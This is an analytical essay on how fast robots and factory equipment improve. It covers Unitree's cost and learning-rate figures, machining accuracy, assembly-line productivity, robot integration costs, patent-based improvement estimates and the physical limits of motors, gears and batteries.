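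Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots share joint drives, battery management and software. The company had already made thousands of four-legged robots by the time it built its first H1, which helps explain why a humanoid sold in a batch of five cost only 73,200 yuan to make. It also left less room for the unit cost to fall afterwards. A company that starts making its own motors gets one large saving, and later savings have to come from improving the motors or making more of them.

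Higher volume has reduced Unitree's labour cost per robot. Across its humanoid and four-legged robots, factory labour cost about 2,800 yuan per robot sold in 2024 and 1,750 in the first nine months of 2025, a fall of 38%, even though humanoids made up a larger share of sales. Unitree attributes the fall to more standardised production and more experienced workers.

Materials, including parts bought from suppliers, rose from 73% of Unitree's production costs in 2024 to 80% in the first nine months of 2025. Eliminating all factory labour and overheads would therefore cut those costs by only a fifth. Any larger reduction has to come from cheaper parts or from designs that use fewer of them.

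The unit cost of Unitree's humanoids has fallen slowly relative to the number it has built. Cumulative sales rose from 415 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, or almost four doublings, while unit cost fell 24%. This is a learning rate of about 7%, meaning that unit cost fell about 7% with each doubling. The figure probably understates what Unitree has learned, because most of its experience with the parts its humanoids and four-legged robots share came from the four-legged robots.

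### The record of four-legged robots

Unitree's four-legged robots provide a longer record with many more sales, and their price followed a very different course.

| Unitree four-legged robots | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 2,403 | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,600 | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Gross margin | 42.4% | 43.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
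| Unit cost (yuan) | 22,300 | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

The unit cost of four-legged robots fell 41% in three years, a rate that would halve it every 3.9 years. Their average price fell only 22%, and at that rate would take about 8.6 years to halve. Cost fell by 9,200 yuan and price by 8,300 yuan, so gross profit per robot barely changed. Lower production costs can account for the entire fall in four-legged robot prices, but they account for only 3% of the fall in humanoid prices.

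The mix of models also affects this record. The Go2 Air, a consumer model, starts at under 10,000 yuan, while power companies and oil firms buy larger machines to inspect their sites. In the first nine months of 2025, the average unit cost was about 12,100 yuan, 46% less than in 2022. The full-year figures imply that it rose to roughly 16,700 yuan in the last quarter, when the average price also rose by about half. Unitree is unlikely to have raised its prices that much. It probably sold more industrial models, because institutional customers often spend their budgets at the end of the year. The 46% decline leaves out the quarter with the highest unit cost, so the full-year decline of 41% is a fairer comparison with 2022.

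These sales also allow a rough test of Wright's law. Counting from the start of 2022, cumulative sales grew from 2,403 at the end of that year to 35,697 at the end of 2025, which is 3.9 doublings. A 41% fall in unit cost over those doublings gives a learning rate of 13%. Unitree had been selling four-legged robots since 2017, and including sales from before 2022 would mean fewer doublings and a higher rate. With 3,000 earlier sales, for example, the rate would be 17%.

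Neither rate is unusual, given that ARK assumed 50% for industrial arms. The cost of Unitree's four-legged robots fell quickly because annual sales grew almost tenfold in three years, and a company can grow that fast much more easily from sales of 2,400 robots than from 240,000.

### Goldman Sachs and Forethought

Goldman Sachs has estimated that the cost of humanoid robots recently fell by 40% a year, compared with the 15–20% a year it had previously forecast. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, used these figures to estimate how fast robot technology improves.

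Forethought treated a halving of cost as a doubling of efficiency, since the same money then buys twice as many robots. Costs halve in 1.4 years if they fall by 40% a year, 3.1 years at 20% and 4.3 years at 15%. Forethought rounded these to a range of one to four years.

Changes in cost can be read as changes in efficiency only if the robots are otherwise the same. Unitree's move from the H1 to the G1 shows how much a change of model can distort an average.

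Both ends of the range are also weakly supported, because neither is based on a long record of robot costs. The fast end is an extrapolation from a recent drop in the cost of a new product that makers were building in small numbers. The slow end comes from a forecast that was too cautious, judging by the bank's later estimate.

Unitree's accounts partly support the slower estimates. The cost of its four-legged robots halved every 3.9 years, and that of its humanoids every 2.6 or eight years, depending on the starting point. Its average humanoid price fell 36% in 2025, close to Goldman Sachs's 40%, but its unit cost fell only 24%. Unitree has unusually low costs and growing sales, so its record may be better than a typical maker's.

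Forethought's range is more reasonable for newer types of robot whose production is growing several-fold than for industrial arms, whose prices have fallen much more slowly. Forethought used the estimate mainly to argue that robots improve more slowly than AI, which can hold even if the estimate is far off. It estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Together, these double the AI work a dollar can buy about every eight months, faster than even the one-year end of the range for robots.

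### Prices after 2025

Other companies provide little evidence of how far humanoid prices could fall. Tesla had not sold its Optimus humanoid to the public by March 2026, so Optimus had no market price to compare with Unitree's. The American firms Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped around 150 robots in 2025, according to Gasgoo, too few to show what large-scale production would cost.

Unitree's listed Chinese competitors have less room to cut prices. In 2024 UBTech's gross margin was 29% and Dobot's was 47%, and both companies lost money, although most of their sales were of other kinds of robots. If they match Unitree's prices, the average humanoid could become cheaper for a while even if no maker has reduced its costs.

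Unitree's growth is slowing. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but it expected revenue in the first half of 2026 to be 36% to 45% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*. Unit sales may have grown faster than revenue if prices kept falling.

Slower growth in production would slow the decline in costs. If cumulative production grew by 40% a year, it would double about every two years, and at a learning rate of 13% to 17%, unit cost would halve every eight to ten years. Costs should fall faster for the next year or two, because Unitree made most of its robots in 2025 and another year at that level would greatly increase its cumulative production.

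Industry forecasts that Unitree cites to investors are more optimistic. They put the world market for four-legged robots at about $180 million and 20,000 units in 2024, or $9,000 per robot. For 2030 they predict more than 560,000 units and 8 billion yuan, or about 14,300 yuan ($2,100) per robot. The average price would have to halve every 2.8 years, falling about three times as fast as Unitree's did between 2022 and 2025. Sales of robots like the Go2 Air to families could lower the average that much even if industrial models stayed at their present prices.

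## Machine tools and assembly lines

Robots are only a small part of the equipment in most factories. Machine tools, assembly lines and the machines that place components on circuit boards all have performance records going back decades, and even the fastest-improving of these took about six years to double in performance.

### Machining accuracy

In 1983 the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi charted how the smallest error achievable in machining had shrunk over several decades, and extended the trend to 2020. Production Machining's *Where Are You on Taniguchi's Chart?* describes the chart's three classes of machining. Normal machining uses ordinary lathes, milling machines and grinders. Precision machining needs more specialised equipment, such as diamond lathes. Ultra-precision machining includes very fine polishing and processes that remove material atom by atom. The errors are in micrometres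 (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre, so a robot arm with a repeatability of 0.02 millimetres can be off by 20 µm.

*Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt, 2001) described the trend as a tenfold improvement every 20 years, which means the error halved every six years. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calibrates the length standards that manufacturers use. *Metrological Issues in Precision-Tolerance Manufacturing* (Swyt, 1993) gave almost the same rate, a threefold improvement every ten years.

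Later figures suggest slower progress. The table combines Swyt's values for 1980 with Production Machining's for 2009. The forecasts are Taniguchi's, as read from the chart by Production Machining and by Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (2019).

| Smallest error | 1980 | 2009 | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal machining | 7.5 µm | about 1 µm | 0.1–0.2 µm |
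| Precision machining | 0.075 µm | 0.01 µm | 0.001–0.005 µm |
| Ultra-precision machining | 0.005 µm | about 0.001 µm | 0.0003 µm |

From 1980 to 2009, the error in normal and precision machining halved about every ten years, and the error in ultra-precision machining halved every 12 or 13 years. These estimates are rough because they come from reading a chart by eye, and people's readings of the same line can differ by a factor of five.

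Zhang and colleagues judged that the state of the art in 2019 was very close to Taniguchi's forecasts, especially in ultra-precision machining. Conventional machining seems to have improved more slowly than he forecast. A 2021 review, *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes*, gives its limit as 0.8 µm, several times the forecast error. The review relies on older studies, so its figure may be out of date. But *Innovations in High- and Ultra-precision Machining* (Uhlmann, Polte and colleagues, 2026) still puts the shape errors of high-precision turning, milling and grinding above 1 µm. If conventional machining reached only 0.8 µm by 2021, its error had halved about every 13 years since 1980.

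A machine's published accuracy also depends on how its maker measures it. Modern Machine Shop's *How Accurate Is Your Machining Center?* compares six common standards and notes that the same machine gets different figures under each. A small improvement between two catalogues may therefore come from a change of standard.

Most improvements in turning, milling and grinding have been gradual, according to a NIST review of machining, although the pace picked up once computers controlled the machines. Progress can be much faster when a customer needs a particular machine. Manufacturers made one mirror segment a month for the Keck telescopes in the 1990s, according to *Some in-process measurement challenges for ultra precision production* (Shore, 2016). Europe's Extremely Large Telescope needed about 800 segments, which would have taken 66 years at that pace. Engineers at Cranfield University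 in Britain built a grinder that could shape one in 20 hours. That time excludes polishing, so it isn't directly comparable with Keck's month per segment, but grinding no longer seriously limited production.

### Electronics placement machines

A placement machine picks components from reels and sets them on a circuit board. A manufacturer told I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, that the first fast models placed 7,000 components an hour. The standard speed then rose from 9,000 to 36,000 an hour in about 15 years, doubling about every seven and a half years.

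Hitachi said in *Direct Drive Modular Mounter “GXH-3”* (2008) that its machine placed 95,000 components an hour on circuit boards, the fastest rate in the industry. Twelve years later, Law's *SMT mounters deliver placement capacity of 80,000 components per hour* (2020) presented a new Hanwha machine as four times as fast as the industry standard, although it was slower than Hitachi's.

That doesn't prove that progress stopped, because a machine's speed depends partly on how many placement heads its maker fits. Fuji sells its machines as modules that a factory can line up side by side. Each module of its 2013 model placed 35,000 components an hour, which was 35% more than the previous model, according to Dataweek's *Component mounter* (2013). Speed per module, or per square metre of floor, would be a fairer measure than speed per machine. Accuracy seems to have changed little, since the 2013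 Fuji machine and the 2020 Hanwha machine were both rated at 25 µm.

I-Connect007's *Modeling an SMT Line to Improve Throughput* explains that makers can also quote the highest speed they ever achieved, or the speed in a standard test for each type of component. A factory can't work out from either figure how many boards it will finish in a day. By 2025, manufacturers cared less about raw speed than about flexibility and how evenly the work was spread along the line, according to I-Connect007's *Smart Automation*.

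### Car assembly lines

Doubling a robot's speed rarely doubles the number of cars an assembly line makes, because the line can go no faster than its slowest station. Suppose a line has three stations that take 50, 60 and 45 seconds per car, so it makes 60 cars an hour. Doubling the speed of the first station would not raise output. Doubling the speed of the second would raise it to only 72 cars an hour, because the first station would then be the slowest.

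Carmakers usually compare plants by labour hours per vehicle, which the annual Harbour Report has tracked in North America since 1989. *Report Card Time* (Gardner, 1998) gives a figure of 17 hours in the 1998 report for Nissan's plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, long the leader. Just Auto reported that the plant set a record of 15.74 hours in the 2003 report. The best plant in 2005 was Ford's in Atlanta, at 15.37 hours, according to Assembly Magazine. At that rate of improvement, the best plant's hours would halve in about 50 years.

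Companies that started further behind improved faster. General Motors cut its hours per vehicle by 22% in five years, according to WardsAuto, a rate that would halve them in about 14 years. The gap between the most and least productive of the six largest carmakers shrank from 10.51 hours per vehicle in 2003 to 3.50 in 2007. These figures also include the hours spent making engines, transmissions and pressed metal parts. The Harbour Report credited leaner processes and buyouts of tens of thousands of workers, as quoted in Autoblog's *Chrysler ties Toyota for most efficient manufacturer in North America* (2008). Much of the improvement came from catching up with known methods, which a company can do only once.

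The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of output per hour in motor vehicle manufacturing, available in FRED's *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, provides a longer record. The index rose from 44.9 in 1987 to 119.2 in 2015, then fell to 98.3 in 2024. Its doubling time was about 20 years up to 2015 and about 33 years over the whole period.

The fall in productivity after 2015 doesn't mean that the machines got worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that labour productivity also reflects the level of output, how fully plants use their capacity, and the skills and effort of workers. Electric cars may have contributed. *30% fewer workers for EV assembly harbinger or myth?* (2025) studied three US assembly plants that had switched fully from petrol to electric cars and found that all three needed more workers per vehicle after the switch, contrary to the common expectation that electric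 cars need less labour. But most of the fall took place between 2015 and 2017, when electric cars were still a tiny part of US production.

### Chip lithography

Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers, are the great exception to this slow progress. They shine light through or off a patterned mask and focus it on a light-sensitive layer on the wafer. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for the narrowest line they can print:

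R = kλ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror system gathers, and k depends on the process. Halving the wavelength halves the width of the line if NA and k stay the same. Chipmakers moved from ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) to extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, a 14-fold reduction. Line width shrank by less than that, because extreme ultraviolet machines have to use mirrors, which gather a narrower cone of light.

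The smallest features in Shore's history of the transistor shrank from 10 µm to 0.02 µm, a factor of 500, or about nine halvings. The number of components on a chip doubled roughly every two years, according to *Recent Developments in Mechanical Ultraprecision Machining for Nano/Micro Device Manufacturing*. Halving the width of features makes room for four times as many components, so if smaller features accounted for all of this growth, their width halved about every four years.

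Four years is not much shorter than the six years that Swyt gave for machining, but the benefits of a halving differ more. A lithography machine prints every component in its field of view at once, so halving the line width can quadruple the number of components per exposure. Halving machining errors doesn't increase the number of cars a carmaker produces, though it may make their engines last longer.

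Lithography machines haven't become cheaper. An extreme ultraviolet machine costs well over $100 million, and each of its mirrors has to be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. Chipmakers can afford the machines because they spread the cost over an enormous number of transistors.

### Equipment prices with and without computers

Economists have also tried to measure how fast equipment as a whole improves. Robert Gordon compiled quality-adjusted prices for American equipment. In 1997, Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used these prices and found that equipment became roughly 3% cheaper a year relative to consumer goods from the 1950s to 1990, a rate that halves its relative price in a little over 20 years. Jason Cummins and Giovanni Violante later extended the series to 2000 and found a faster decline in the 1990s.

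These averages include computers, which fell in price much faster than other equipment. For example, if computers make up a tenth of equipment spending and their price falls by 15% a year (both figures are invented), a 3% annual fall in the average price means that other equipment gets only about 1.7% cheaper a year. At that rate, its price takes 41 years to halve, instead of the 23 years implied by the average. The IFR's quality-adjusted robot prices had the same problem.

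Economists can separate computing from machinery by sorting investment into categories. *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) puts computers, communications equipment and software in one group, and vehicles and other machinery in another. It calculates the price of each group by dividing firms' spending in current prices by the volume of equipment they bought. "Other machinery" still includes farm and office equipment as well as machine tools, and its measured price depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality.

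### What a working robot costs

A robot arm by itself is of little use to a factory. The factory also needs a gripper or welding torch, fixtures to hold the parts, safety equipment, and engineers to program the arm and connect it to the line. Together these make up the integration cost, which usually exceeds the price of the arm.

BCG estimated the full cost of a spot-welding robot in the American car industry at $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, including installation. The robot's hardware and software made up a quarter of the 2014 total. The table compares BCG's estimate with an arc-welding example from Robot Industries' *The CFO's Guide to Robotic Welding*. The arc-welding example is a vendor's illustration for potential buyers, not a record of an actual project.

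| Cost | Spot welding, BCG | Arc welding, Robot Industries |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and controls | about $33,000 (25%) | $60,000 (36%) |
| Engineering and installation | $46,000 (35%) | $25,000 (15%) |
| Tooling, safety and other equipment | about $54,000 (40%) | $70,000 (42%) |
| Training | not listed | $10,000 (6%) |
| Total | $133,000 | $165,000 |

In the arc-welding example, the $70,000 consists of $20,000 for the welding equipment, $35,000 for fixtures and a machine to position the parts, and $15,000 for light curtains and fencing.

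A cheaper arm therefore lowers the total cost only modestly. If the arm is a third of the cost, halving its price cuts the total by a sixth. In BCG's case, where the arm is a quarter of the cost, the saving would be an eighth. Industrial arms have been getting about 3% cheaper a year, which by itself lowers the cost of a system by about 1% a year when the arm is a third of it.

Integration has also become cheaper. BCG's figure for engineering costs fell from $81,000 to $46,000 in about a decade, which accounts for most of the $49,000 reduction in the total. Some of the saving came from software that turns design drawings into instructions for the robot. At the rate it fell over that decade, the total would take about 20 years to halve, before adjusting for inflation. BCG also estimated that performance improved by 5% a year. Combined with the lower cost, this meant that the work a given sum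 could buy grew by 8% a year and doubled in nine years.

BCG's account of the remaining costs is less convincing. It says the cost of peripheral equipment, such as sensors and safety barriers, was plunging. But if the robot cost a quarter of the total in 2014 and had become 40% cheaper in a decade, the cost of everything other than the robot and the engineering rose from about $46,000 to $54,000. Rounding is unlikely to explain the increase, though the remainder may include items that BCG doesn't count as peripherals.

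Collaborative robots avoid some of these costs. Universal Robots sold its UR5 arm for $34,000 and put the average installed cost at about $50,000, so the arm was about two-thirds of the total. A collaborative welding robot can often work without a fence and is easier to program, according to Automation World's *Robotic Welding Cells*. Traditional robots run faster and suit long production runs, in which the factory can spread the programming cost over many parts.

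A simple robot installation can also increase output without improving the machines around it. Phylrich, a small Californian maker of taps, could produce 400 valves a month on its milling machine with two shifts. It then bought a UR5 robot arm to load and unload the machine around the clock. The machine stood idle less, and Phylrich filled an order for 700 valves in 11 days.

Larger changes may require a factory to rearrange its whole production process. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) recounts that as electric motors gradually replaced older sources of power, firms redesigned their layouts and processes around them. This redesign would have added costs beyond the price of the motors.

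### From order to full output

After a factory orders a robot cell, engineers design it, choosing the layout, grippers and fixtures. They then order or make the components, assemble the cell and test it, usually in their own workshop. Next they install it in the factory and connect it to power, controls and neighbouring machines. During qualification, they check that the cell is safe and makes good parts. Finally, during ramp-up, workers remove the causes of jams and stoppages until the cell reaches its planned output.

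A small collaborative arm can be at work within days, while a new car body line can take more than a year. As an illustration, a medium-sized cell might take eight weeks to design, 12 to build, two to install, two to qualify and eight to ramp up, for a total of 32 weeks. If software halved the time for design and ramp-up, the cell would reach full output in 24 weeks. Even if design and ramp-up took no time, the other steps would still take 16 weeks.

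Software helps most where engineers would otherwise calculate, program or measure by hand. They can test a layout in simulation and write the robot's program before the cell is built. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield developed methods to calibrate machine tools in less than an hour instead of several days. Simulation can also help production ramp up faster. On the circuit-board lines that I-Connect007 describes, engineers compared the actual time per board with the simulated time and corrected the causes of delay until the two matched.

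Software can do less to speed up the delivery of a gearbox or the machining of a steel fixture. Qualification also requires making a minimum number of parts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one part in 1,000 is defective, a factory has to make about 3,000 parts in a row without a defect, which takes 50 hours at one part a minute. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 is defective would take about 300,000 parts and nearly seven months of continuous running. A factory can shorten the test by measuring how far each part is from its tolerance limits instead of only counting defects, but it still has to make enough parts to measure.

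## Why rates of improvement differ between machines, chips and software

Robot arms, machine tools and car plants have taken from about six years to several decades to double their performance or halve their costs. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled in months. Part of the difference comes from how quickly makers gain experience. Machines also improve more slowly because their parts depend on one another more than pieces of software do, and some parts are already close to physical limits.

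### Predicted rates for 1,757 technologies

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates how fast performance improves in 1,757 fields, which contain 97% of the US patents studied. The rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks. The 20 fastest fields all involve software, while the slowest include candles, handles and towing hitches. The final version of the study gives a slightly narrower range of 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

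Performance grows as e^(Kt), where K is the field's rate of improvement, so it doubles in about 0.69/K years. The average rate of 19.2% implies a doubling time of 3.6 years, but a few very fast fields pull the average up. More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes over five and a half years to double. Performance in network management would double in under four months, about as fast as METR's time horizon.

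These rates are predictions from patents, which Singh and colleagues made in three steps:

- They sorted patents into fields by combining the US and international classification systems. For example, 20,575 patents belong both to the US class for internal-combustion engines and to its international counterpart.
- They calculated each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents. They adjusted this for age and for citation habits in different fields.
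- They used 30 technologies with known performance records to estimate how improvement rises with centrality, and applied the result to all 1,757 fields.

The formula has the form

K = e^(aX + b) · e^(σ²/2)

where X is the average centrality of a field's patents on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b come from the 30 technologies. The last factor corrects for fitting the equation to logarithms, with σ² as the variance of the errors.

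Centrality could predict improvement because a field with central patents can use advances made elsewhere. For instance, better lasers helped chipmakers print smaller circuits, and a robot maker can buy a better camera or processor without inventing it.

### How good the predictions are

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the 30 performance records alongside predictions from a close variant of the method. The table shows six that matter for robots and other factory equipment. Where the data series were long enough, the measured rates use only record-setting values since 1976.

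| Technology and measure | Years of data | Measured rate | Doubling time | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years | 7.7% |
| Milling machines, power relative to error | 1939–2012 | 3.4% | 20 years | 4.2% |
| Permanent magnets, energy per volume | 1917–2008 | 4.8% | 14 years | 17.9% |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 10 years | 12.1% |
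| Cameras, sensitivity to light | 1987–2008 | 15.6% | 4.4 years | 34.1% |
| Processors, transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 43.6% |

The method ranks technologies fairly well, but nine of the 30 predictions are off by more than a factor of two. Errors could be larger in fields that were not used to fit the equation. The predicted rate for electric motors is two and a half times the measured rate, and for magnets it is almost four times.

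The Wall Street Journal's Christopher Mims put the rate of improvement in robotics at 18.5% a year, according to *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a post on the economist's blog Supply Side Liberal. At that rate, performance doubles about every four years. But robotics doesn't appear in Singh and colleagues' 2020 tables of the largest, fastest and slowest fields, so it is unclear which patents the figure covers. The choice of patents could matter a great deal, because the international patent classification system puts robot arms in the same broad class as hand tools, one of the slowest-improving fields.

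The 18.5% figure is also much higher than the 3% to 6% annual improvement in industrial robot quality implied by the IFR's price index. If the robotics prediction is too high by the same factor as the one for electric motors, the true rate is about 7.5% and the doubling time about nine years. BCG also estimated a doubling time of nine years for spot-welding systems, although it measured how much work a given sum could buy. The 18.5% rate is more believable if it includes advances in cameras and control software as well as the arm.

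The software predictions have a different weakness, because none of the 30 technologies used for the equation is software. The fastest of them, optical telecommunications, improved by 65% a year, so a predicted rate of 228.8% is an extrapolation far beyond the records. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods.

Even so, the gap between software and machinery is probably too large to be this kind of error. The gap also appears within a single product. Singh and colleagues predict that internal-combustion engines improve by 14% a year, compared with 176% for the software that measures and calculates how an engine is running.

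Spending more on research may do little to close the gap. The number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates of improvement. Singh and colleagues conclude that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a field. But this is weak evidence, because they compared patent counts with predicted rates, not measured ones, and their centrality measure already partly adjusts for the number of patents.

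### One learning rate, many speeds

Under Wright's law, how fast costs fall depends on both the learning rate and the growth of production. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical learning rate, meaning that unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, unit cost halves after about 3.1 doublings. This takes about 25 years if cumulative production doubles every eight years, but only about 1.6 years if it doubles every six months.

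| Time for unit cost to halve | Production doubles every 8 years | Every 2 years | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 10% | 53 years | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| Learning rate of 20% | 25 years | 6.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Learning rate of 30% | 16 years | 3.9 years | 1 year |

If makers have built six million industrial arms so far and annual sales of 600,000 keep growing by 6% a year, cumulative production will double in about eight years. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost would fall by 2.7% a year.

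The cost of making Unitree's humanoids fell much faster in 2025, despite a learning rate of only about 7%, because the company's cumulative sales doubled almost four times that year.

It is uncertain, though, how much of a cost decline comes from production itself. In a 2020 study cited by Singh and colleagues, François Lafond and others found that growing experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products in the Second World War. If the same were true of robots, a boom in production would speed up only about half of the decline.

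### Parts that affect other parts

McNerney and colleagues built a model to explain why learning rates differ. In the model, a product consists of parts, and changing one part can change the cost of others. Engineers pick a part at random and try new versions of it and of every part it affects. They keep the new versions only if the total cost of those parts falls.

The simplest case is a part that affects nothing else. Suppose its cost starts at 1 and each attempt produces a random new cost between 0 and 1. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts are improvements, but at 0.1 only one in ten is. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t), so it takes nine attempts to reach a tenth of the starting cost and 99 to reach a hundredth.

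Progress slows further when a change affects several parts. Suppose each part already costs a tenth of its maximum:

- If a change affects one part, one attempt in 10 succeeds.
- If it affects two parts, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.2, and one attempt in 50 succeeds.
- If it affects three parts, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, and about one attempt in 220 succeeds.

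With d parts, each at a fraction c of its maximum cost, the chance is (dc)^d / d! if dc is at most 1.

McNerney and colleagues showed that in the long run cost follows

C ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

where m is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part (it equals 1 in the examples above). If engineers make attempts in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd), and unit cost halves after γd doublings. A value of 1 gives a learning rate of 50%, 3 gives 21%, and 6 gives 11%.

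ARK's assumption of a 50% learning rate for industrial robots holds only if γd is 1. If γ is 1, d must also be 1, which means engineers could improve each part without affecting any other. Unitree's 13% for four-legged robots corresponds to a γd of about 5. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a product with a thousand nearly independent parts can improve as fast as one with ten.

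In most products, some parts affect more of the design than others do. A part can become cheaper when engineers change it directly, or when they change another part that affects it. McNerney and colleagues found that the easiest of these routes determines how fast the part improves. The whole product eventually improves only as fast as its slowest part, so d in the formula becomes

d* = the largest value, across all parts, of the smallest d that can improve that part

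The following robot, with invented dependencies, shows how this works.

| Part | A change affects | Smallest d that can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Control program | only the program | 1 |
| Gear | gear and motor | 2 |
| Motor | motor, gear and frame | 2, by changing the gear |
| Frame | frame, motor, gear and program | 3, by changing the motor |

Here d* is 3 because of the frame. With γ at 1, the robot's learning rate settles at 21%, although the program alone would have a rate of 50%. If the program and the frame cost the same at first, a 16-fold increase in attempts cuts the program's cost to about 6% of its starting value and the frame's to about 40%. The frame then makes up 86% of their combined cost, so further improvements to the program hardly make the robot cheaper.

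When one part is much harder to improve than the rest, costs in the model stay flat for long periods and occasionally fall sharply. The switch from hydraulic to electric actuators in early industrial robots resembles one of those drops.

Engineers don't search at random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled designer should do better than the model. Designers can also remove dependencies. For example, a standard mounting plate at the end of a robot arm lets a factory change the gripper without changing the arm.

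### Evidence from patents

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee tested whether technologies with more dependencies improve more slowly. The best evidence would be engineers' charts of which parts affect which, but Basnet and Magee found such a chart for only one technology with a known rate of improvement. So they instead counted six words or word stems, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 fields.

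Inventors often use these words when one part causes trouble for another. For example, one patent for a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, describes how to prevent its liquid from leaking and damaging nearby components. Milling machines had the fifth-highest count of these words among the 27 fields, and CT scanners had the lowest.

Fields with fewer of these words improved faster. A field's rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of its word count, which accounts for about a third of the variation in rates. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 fields, so it doesn't depend on one or two unusual technologies. But mechanical engineers may simply write "prevent" more often than electronics engineers do, so the result supports the model but doesn't show that dependencies cause the slow progress.

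Basnet and Magee also give a physical reason, from the engineer Daniel Whitney, why machines have more dependencies than chips. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can largely isolate the components from one another. A machine has to pass power efficiently from part to part, so the parts must match. For example, a robot's gear has to suit the motor's speed and torque as well as the load.

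High power also produces heat, vibration and other side effects that designers have to control. Because weight is limited, they use one part for several functions. The casing of a robot's forearm, for example, may hold a motor, support the load and carry heat away, so making it thinner can impair any of these functions.

A heavier part in a robot arm adds load to the joints that support it. If a new wrist motor weighs one kilogram more and sits a metre from the shoulder, the shoulder motor needs about 10 newton-metres more torque to hold the arm out straight. The arm may then need a larger shoulder motor, a stronger gear and a stiffer base. By contrast, a programmer can often replace a slow routine with a faster one that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, without changing the rest of the program.

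### Motors and gears

Electric motors cannot become much more efficient. Large industrial motors already convert well over 90% of the electricity they use into mechanical power, and no motor can exceed 100%. Raising efficiency from 90% to 95% yields less than 6% more work from the same electricity.

Raising a motor's efficiency from 90% to 95% reduces the power it draws by only about 5% but cuts its waste heat by more than half. When delivering 900 watts, the motor wastes 47 watts instead of 100. This matters because heat limits how much torque a motor can sustain. Torque rises roughly in proportion to the current in the windings, but the heat they produce rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque by raising the current produces about four times as much heat in the windings.

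A stronger magnetic field would also raise torque, but the iron in a motor saturates at about two tesla, beyond which extra current strengthens the field very little. Better permanent magnets help designers make a motor smaller or lighter. In Triulzi and Magee's records, the energy that magnets store per unit of volume rose 4.8% a year up to 2008.

Measuring motors by power per kilogram can make progress look faster than it is for a robot. Power is torque multiplied by speed, so a motor that spins twice as fast with the same torque has twice the power. But it can't lift a heavier load unless the robot also has a reducer with a higher ratio to turn the extra speed into torque.

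A gear reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 cuts the motor's speed to a hundredth and, because of friction, multiplies its torque by slightly less than 100. The force passes through small contact surfaces, which gradually wear and leave play between the teeth. Play of one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, lets the end of a one-metre arm move by 0.3 millimetres, about 15 times the repeatability of a precise arm.

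Harder materials and better lubricants slow wear, but heavy loads sharply shorten the life of moving parts. Engineers estimate that a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so a 26% heavier load cuts its life in half.

### Batteries and hands

The energy that batteries store per kilogram grew by 7% a year between 1970 and 2004, a rate that doubles it about every ten years. Lithium-ion cells now commonly hold about 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram. A hypothetical robot that uses an average of 500 watts would need four kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift, or 16 kilograms of cells at 250 watt-hours per kilogram. The robot would also need energy to carry that weight.

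Chemistry limits how much energy a battery cell can store. In most lithium-ion cells, one electrode is graphite, which needs six carbon atoms to hold each lithium atom. A manufacturer can use thinner foil and a lighter case, but it can't change that ratio without changing the material. Silicon holds far more lithium per kilogram, but it swells as the battery charges and tends to crack. Improving batteries therefore depends on finding new materials that also last.

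Robot hands are hard to improve because strength, sensitivity and durability have to fit into a small space, although hands have no limit as definite as a motor's 100% efficiency. A hand that grasps something every five seconds for 16 hours a day closes about 3.5 million times in 300 working days. Its cables, joints and small gears have to survive that use, and a finger has little room for thicker ones.

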